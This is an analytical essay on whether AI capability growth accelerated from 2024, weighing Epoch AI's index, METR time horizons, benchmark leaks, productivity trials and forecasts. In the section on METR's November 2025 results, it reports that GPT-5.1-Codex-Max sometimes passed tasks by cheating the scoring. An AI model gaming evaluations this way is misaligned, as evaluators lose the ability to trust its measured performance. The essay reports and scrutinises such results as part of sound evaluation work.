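The record stayed flat for a year partly because other companies were still catching up with GPT-4, an unusually good model. Anthropic went from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus seven months later, but this raised the record by only 0.3 points. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 led for so long both because it was exceptional when it came out and because competition was weaker then than it is now. The December analysis supports the first explanation. Refitting its two trend lines to the published scores gives a value of about 120.5 at GPT-4's release, which puts GPT-4 roughly five points ahead of the trend.

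OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, scored 126.0, almost the same as the original GPT-4, so OpenAI wasn't pulling further ahead. Judging by the index, people who said in early 2024 that the best available model was about as good as the best one a year earlier were correct.

That impression was out of date by the time of the Orion reports in November 2024, though not obviously. o1-mini then held the record at 136.6, 10.4 points above GPT-4. That was a gain of about 6 points a year over the 20 months since GPT-4's release, compared with about 7 points in a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So even someone with today's scores could have concluded in November 2024 that progress had been slightly slower since GPT-4 than before it. Five weeks later, o1 raised the average since GPT-4 to more than 9 points a year.

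People who had used only OpenAI's standard chat models had even more reason to believe in a plateau, because GPT-4o scored only about three points higher than the original GPT-4.

Epoch AI did not publish the index until late 2025, so nobody could consult it in November 2024. Its scale depends on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the scores for older models also rely on benchmark results that researchers collected later. In November 2024, people had their own experience and individual benchmarks, many of which were close to saturation.

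If the index had existed then, it might not have revealed the speedup, but it would have given little support to the idea that progress was about to stop. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line to the frontier scores up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and extends this upward trend over the next year. The models that followed scored slightly higher than the line predicted.

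## The speedup in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizons also rose faster from 2024 on. They measure progress in minutes of human work, while Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary points. On METR's January 2026 set of tasks, the best models' horizon doubled about every three months in 2024 and 2025, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Some speedup is very likely, but its size depends heavily on which tasks METR uses and where the trend starts, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

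### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 9-minute task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an 8-hour task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

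METR timed skilled people on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without a successful attempt, a researcher estimated the length. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

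p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function that Epoch AI uses in its index. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, was about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are about h divided by t.

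| Length of task | Odds of success (59 minutes ÷ length) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 59 minutes | even | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

A 59-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model may be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

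The method depends on the time a task takes people being a good guide to how difficult it is for models. This is true of METR's tasks, at least overall. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of that time and how often models failed the task.

### From seven months to three

The March 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It estimated that task length doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The newest models seemed to be improving faster than this trend, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. But only six models dated from 2024 or 2025, and Kwa and colleagues wrote that the gap was difficult to distinguish from noise. In its summary of the paper, METR was confident only of a range of one to four doublings a year, which includes both rates.

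In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. It then retested 14 models. The yearly growth factors in this table are 2^(365/d), where d is the horizon's doubling time in days.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
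|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

Over two years, a one-minute horizon would grow to 13 minutes at the slowest of these paces and to almost five hours at the fastest.

The top row is the same for both sets of tasks partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The row also includes the fast years, so it understates the difference between the earlier and later pace.

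The middle row is the best evidence in the table for a speedup, because METR published 95% intervals for it. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, so the long-run figure of 196 days was still plausible. On the new tasks, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196. METR gave no interval for the trend since 2024.

### How much the trend depends on the tasks

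The revision lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's, which increased the ratio between them from about 25 to about 61, although neither model had changed. The average doubling time between the two models fell from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributes only a small share of the changes to the new testing software it adopted at the same time.

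The estimated task length for OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell even further, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That version had been well ahead of the March version on the old tasks, but the two are almost level on the new ones, so the trend for 2023 looks nearly flat, as it does on Epoch AI's index.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This argument is sensible for models of similar ability, but it works less well for GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take a few hours. In the revision, the two models' horizons moved in opposite directions.

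The evidence is weakest for long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, frontier models' progress in 2025 was between time horizons of one and four hours, and only 14 of the original tasks were in that range. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. METR (2026) later found that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

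Errors of this kind can change the slope if they affect one end of the scale more than the other. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using other people's estimates of how long each problem takes, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which lowered the weaker models' horizons and made the later rise look steeper. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the long tasks could similarly distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

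The estimates for individual models are very rough. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions cuts the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

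Measurement error may well have exaggerated the speedup, but the speedup is probably real, because most of the known errors are too small to account for it. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If the longest tasks took people half as long as METR estimates, the newest models would lose one doubling, and the average doubling time would rise to about 100 days. The curve-fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, which is about a third of a doubling. The doubling time would return to 196 days only if the newest horizons were overstated about 22-fold relative to those from the start of 2024.

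A more basic problem is that each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time tasks take humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

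This matters for the speedup because the best models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 started near the bottom, and OpenAI's o1 had passed the top by December 2024, with a horizon of 39 minutes. Some of the quick doublings of 2024 may therefore have been unusually easy. If so, the later doublings were harder, and the growth of 2025 is more impressive than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost matched the horizons from METR's approach, which suggests that the overall shape of METR's chart doesn't depend much on the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

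### What might have caused the faster trend

Reasoning training is the explanation for the speedup with the best statistical support, because fitting separate trend lines to models with and without reasoning gave the best forecasts in Epoch AI's April 2026 tests. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speedup in METR's data to October 2024, the month after OpenAI released o1-preview, and estimated it at 40%.

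One objection is that some models without reasoning training already lie on the faster line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists five frontier models from 2024 in METR's data. Only o1-preview and o1 had reasoning training, while the other three were GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some fits to METR's data also put the bend in the first half of 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The early date is weak evidence on its own, because fits that use joined lines tend to place a sudden jump too early, but the position of the Claude models is harder to dismiss.

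Reinforcement learning on code and other multi-step tasks could explain both groups, because a model can learn from such training without learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Kwa and colleagues suggested this in March 2025, calling the method "agency training", meaning post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks that take many actions. Some people outside Anthropic guessed that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, because the model was unusually good at software engineering for its time.

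The models' mistakes fit this explanation. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failed attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. One would expect practice on long tasks to teach a model to try something else, but o1 also had reasoning training, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

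METR's doubling time is 89 days for the trend that starts in 2024 and 131 days for the one that starts in 2023, partly because only the 2023 trend includes the nearly flat year after GPT-4. That flat year doesn't explain why 131 days is so much shorter than 196. If anything, starting from a model as far ahead of its rivals as GPT-4 should make the 2023 trend look slower.

It is also unclear whether the pace changed permanently or the models gained a one-time boost. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. But it added that the data would also fit a single jump when o3 was released in April 2025, followed by growth close to the old rate. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay on the revision, saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons,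 with little movement after GPT-4, then a rapid climb, and a return to the earlier slope after o3.

The essay attributed the faster growth to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, and predicted that the speedup would fade in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable part of their computing budgets. Kwa and colleagues also thought the boost could be temporary, but considered it more likely that agency training would keep growth above the 2019–2024 rate.

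Ge and colleagues argue that the data don't support exponential growth. They treat a model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. In their fit, the base curve passed its steepest point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. When they instead fitted one S-curve to all the horizons, its steepest point was 6 June 2025. They offer this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

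Their account of staggered technologies is reasonable and would explain how an exponential trend could continue for years and then stop. The evidence for the single S-curve is much weaker. They fitted it to raw minutes, so a handful of recent models with long horizons largely determine its shape. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. When the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although the lower end of the interval was under two hours. METR objects to such fits in general because small changes can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of a curve.

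### What METR reported during the plateau debate

METR's results in the second half of 2025 showed no sign of a plateau. Its summer progress report raised the possibility of faster growth but also described a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, so METR was not publishing only good news about AI.

In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and called it an "on-trend improvement". The estimate fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, and within the 95% interval of both, so it couldn't distinguish between the two rates. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, but the later tests on METR's public data don't depend on its wording.

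The estimate also depended on how METR scored the model. The model sometimes passed a task by cheating, for example by exploiting the scoring, and METR counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven tasks that METR considered faulty would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion.

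A trend in time horizons needs many more than two points, because models released in the same month can differ widely. Between these two OpenAI models, the horizon rose by 18% in three and a half months, or one doubling every 14 months, which on its own could suggest a slowdown. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its estimated horizon was almost 80% longer.

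## Do benchmark gains show general and useful progress?

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both rose faster from 2024 on, but both measure performance on tests. A sceptic can accept the measurements and still argue that leaked answers and targeted training inflated the scores, that models improved mainly at tasks a program can mark, and that higher scores bring little benefit at work. Each objection is partly true. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the slope of a trend, so inflation can create a false speedup only if it keeps growing.

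### Leaked answers and training for the test

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. Because the projects are public, a model's training data can include both the bugs and the human fixes. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rated this risk as high and criticised the benchmark's focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

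In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention, such as a particular function name.

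OpenAI also found that some tasks had leaked. When it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its ID.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions. If models could not pass any of the 82 flawed tasks without leaked information, their highest possible score would be about 84%, so progress would appear to stall as they approached it. Leaks raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about 6 percentage points of its score. Leaks probably helped on ordinary tasks too, but OpenAI didn't estimate by how much.

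Subtracting even several times that amount would still leave most of the rise on this benchmark, where the top score went from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Earlier models were probably trained on many of the same public fixes, so leaks could explain the rise only if newer models had memorized far more of those fixes.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified labelled the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that models can't look up the answer, but neither step removes what a model learned in training. In February 2026, scores rose significantly because Epoch AI improved its testing setup and raised its limits on model output, not because the models were better.

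OpenAI had recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too lenient, which makes the 80.3% suspicious. But the score still more than doubles, from 23% to 50%, even if every broken task is subtracted from the later score and none from the earlier one.

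Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, is a clear case of a company tuning a model for a particular ranking. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised a score of 1417 in LMArena's blind votes, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the released model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

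*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even without tuning. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Llama 4 Maverick did much worse on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the model scores 132 and ranked 15th of 101 at release, about 13 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader at the time. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, so a company would have to tune its model for many of them at once to shift its score. This offers less protection if every developer trains heavily for maths and coding tests in general.

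New tests from outside organisations are a better check on leaks. In CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, models must carry out complete cyberattacks in a simulated setting. Only runs that succeed from start to finish count. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 0%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in April 2026, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the results from different laboratories are comparable.

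Memorising a published bug fix would do little to help a model complete a long attack, so it is hard to attribute this rise to leaks. But the results cover only seven months and one kind of work, and without scores for models from 2023, they can't show whether progress sped up.

Some of the rise in scores also came from letting models reason for longer, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. People on a budget may not be able to afford the extra reasoning, but the models still solved the tasks.

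### Evidence outside maths and code

After finding no speedup on WeirdML, Epoch AI warned that the speedup on other measures might not extend to work that is hard to check. Testing this would require a measure of writing, judgement, forecasting or professional work that covers models from 2023 to 2026 without saturating. None of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis meets that description. Epoch AI said the limiting factor in its work was the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models, and that it particularly wanted ones outside programming and maths.

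There are shorter records for some other kinds of task, and they show large gains. Epoch AI's page on Llama 4 Maverick lists its scores beside the best that any model has reached since:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Best score since |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | Everyday reasoning | 28% | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 0% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 67% | 97% |
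| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 6% | 55% |

Maverick was well behind the frontier, so the table overstates how far the frontier moved. But Grok 4 scored only about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in summer 2025, and the rise from there to 96% is still very large. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models improved only at maths and programming.

These benchmarks provide much less evidence about whether progress has sped up. Nobody can compare the pace on ARC-AGI-2 before and after 2024, because early models scored close to zero. GPQA Diamond has a longer record, but scores have reached 97%, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

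All four benchmarks also have fixed answers. They can show gains beyond maths and code, but not in work without a single right answer, such as deciding which of two business plans is sounder.

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to that kind of work. Professionals write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI introduced it only in 2025, so comparing the pace before and after 2024 would require running several generations of older models on it. Preference votes, such as those in which people chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 with reasoning, are weak evidence of smaller gains in ordinary conversation, because they reflect taste as well as quality.

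The evidence therefore doesn't show whether progress on writing, judgement or most professional work sped up. A speedup in maths and coding is a poor reason to assume one elsewhere, because developers could use automatic marking to train models on maths and coding tasks.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Even within programming, a professional might reject work that passes a benchmark. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted, without telling them which came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

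After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the tests. Some repairs broke other code or didn't fix the bug, while others worked but were badly written.

METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed some of the style problems.

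The study also gives a rare indication of whether progress is slower when people do the marking, because the same repairs were scored both automatically and by human reviewers. Across five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the human-reviewed score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic one, with a standard error of 5.5. When only models that led the field at release are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The evidence that human-reviewed scores were lower than automatic ones is strong, but the evidence that the gap was widening is weak.

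### Did AI make developers faster?

A randomised trial can measure usefulness more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers working on large, mature projects that they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

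Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts also predicted large savings. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores don't measure time saved. The best models of early 2025 could solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet these developers got slower. Users' impressions can also be wrong in either direction, since many chatbot users had missed real progress while these developers saw a benefit that wasn't there.

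The result applies to a narrow setting. The participants knew their code extremely well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other work. A single trial also can't show how quickly AI's usefulness was growing.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

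By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

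The tasks developers withheld were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are more likely too low than too high. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. It estimates a 6% speedup over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to benefit substantially. If the withheld tasks resembled the second group, leaving them out would have lowered the average.

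METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the conclusion relies on interviews as well as data, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. METR calls the later experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

### From more code to more software

Two larger studies from 2026 use records of what developers produced. They don't depend on people agreeing to work without AI, but they lack the random assignment used in METR's trials.

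*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Proposed changes per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing AI users with colleagues in the same months gives a more cautious estimate of AI's effect, a factor of 1.46.

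The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat, but developers reverse only the worst mistakes, so this measure may miss a decline in quality. Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68% as AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company had unusually favourable conditions, including no limits on AI use, and its monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

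*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and finished releases by 30%.

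To explain the shrinkage, they use a model in which each stage of production combines output from the previous stage with human effort. With their estimates in the standard form of the equation, it is

output = (0.75·X^(−3) + 0.25·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. The exponent of −3 means that each is a poor substitute for the other. If X grew without limit and H stayed at 1, output would rise by only 59%, because someone still has to review and assemble the code.

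Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The table compares the model's predictions with the measured gains, and also shows the gains from agents that work alongside a developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting value | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
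| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Proposed changes | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The agents' 187% gain in files is far above the 59% ceiling, which suggests that agents also do some of the work that autocomplete leaves to people. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve. Releases still did not double, and the release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting the tools.

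Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

These results make it risky to infer useful output from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that AI coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. In the GitHub study, agents also increased lines of code about eightfold, but releases rose by only 20%.

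The two studies conflict on whether better models made developers more productive. He et al. found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, though by the last release the comparison group had only 36 developers without AI. In the GitHub data, the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its early adopters rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This is consistent with stronger models raising productivity, but the data end about a month after the release.

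Computer security offers a more direct example of a benchmark gain followed by real-world change. Epoch AI counted serious software vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations around the time Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's access programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, so more searching may explain much of the increase. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

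### How much of the speedup remains

Leaks and targeted training inflated individual scores, but they probably explain only a small part of the speedup. Growth on Epoch AI's index rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. For inflation to explain the whole increase, it would have to add an extra 7.2 points every year, almost half of the later gains. Neither OpenAI's audits nor the Llama 4 episode suggests inflation that large and that persistent across dozens of benchmarks.

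The objection about tasks that can be graded automatically is stronger. It doesn't cast doubt on the speedup in maths and coding, but it does mean that a speedup in general AI ability hasn't been established.

The doubts about usefulness are also well founded, but they mostly concern how much a gain is worth rather than how quickly gains arrived. The main exception is METR's study of repairs, which found evidence of slower progress under human review, but that evidence nearly disappears when the analysis includes only the leading models. Developers seem to have got more from AI between early 2025 and early 2026. Without comparable studies from before 2024, nobody can say whether gains in usefulness sped up along with gains in scores.

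## How each side's predictions held up in 2026

Epoch AI and METR both found the speedup in past scores, so a better test is whether later models kept up the faster pace. They did through the first half of 2026, when the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about the same rate as it had since late 2024. This contradicts the plateau that many people saw in GPT-5. The most aggressive forecasts for 2025 were also wrong. It is less clear whether the faster pace will last, or whether progress has sped up a second time at Anthropic.

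### What people predicted

The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025 are hard to judge because most didn't include a number or a date. Gary Marcus said of GPT-5 that scaling hadn't led to AGI, which could be true however fast benchmark scores rise. The Financial Times and Bloomberg Government articles about GPT-5 suggested that language models had more or less levelled off. If they had, the next year's models should have been little better than GPT-5.

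People who expected very fast progress were more specific. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI improving at an increasing rate. When METR published its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) posted them on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*, and other commenters compared them with the scenario. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting a very fast year.

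Others thought the speedup was real but temporary, because developers had scaled up reinforcement learning quickly from a small base. Epoch AI warned of this in September 2025, and an early 2026 essay on METR's revised time horizons made a forecast based on the idea. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a more neutral forecast she had made on 14 January by extending METR's trend.

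| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (2025) | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| AI 2027's fastest curve (2025) | 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August |
| Greenblatt's very fast scenario (2025) | 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Epoch AI (September 2025) | Post-training can't keep growing this fast for much more than a year | Index still on its trend in June 2026 |
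| Cotra (January 2026) | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |
| Essay on METR's revision (early 2026) | Doubling time back to seven months by the end of 2026 | Not yet settled |

AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast was too high, but the benchmark was a poor test because flawed tasks may have capped legitimate scores at about 84%. The missed time-horizon forecasts are more informative. The 80% horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months to meet the 4-hour forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model on METR's tasks at the end of 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under five hours. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little under an hour.

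Claude Opus 4.6 reached the eight hours Greenblatt had predicted in February 2026, about half a year late. Anyone who expected models to stop improving was off by much more.

### The index after GPT-5

The plateau claims can be tested by comparing what each view from August 2025 implied for the following summer. By that August, six reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, had each set a record on Epoch AI's index. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.0 points a year. The table extends that line to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and compares it with two slower possibilities.

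| Progress after GPT-5 | Best score in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| At the pace of models without reasoning (6 points a year) | 155 |
| Along the line through the six reasoning models | 162.0 |
| Actual score of Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so even its lower end is well above the two slower forecasts. Nobody could have drawn this trend line in August 2025, because Epoch AI had not yet published the index. But the line uses no model released after GPT-5, so the close match isn't a result of fitting it to later scores.

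Epoch AI's own September 2026 line, fitted to all 13 reasoning models that set records, gives 162.0 for the same date. It rises 14 points a year, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Because the fit included Fable 5, the line describes the trend well but is a weaker test of it.

Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of 15.5 points a year held up well. The newest model it covered was Gemini 3 Pro. From Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5, the record rose by 9.4 points in 203 days, or 17 points a year. The rate falls to 13 points a year if the period is extended to mid-August 2026, when Epoch AI's September data end, because no model had beaten Fable 5 by then.

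By 13 August, Fable 5's record had stood for 65 days, longer than any other since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored just below it, at 161.1 and 161.6. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the records of o1-mini and o1 each stood for more than three months without a lasting change in pace. The lower bound of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record-holder in mid-August was also 161.2, below Fable 5's score.

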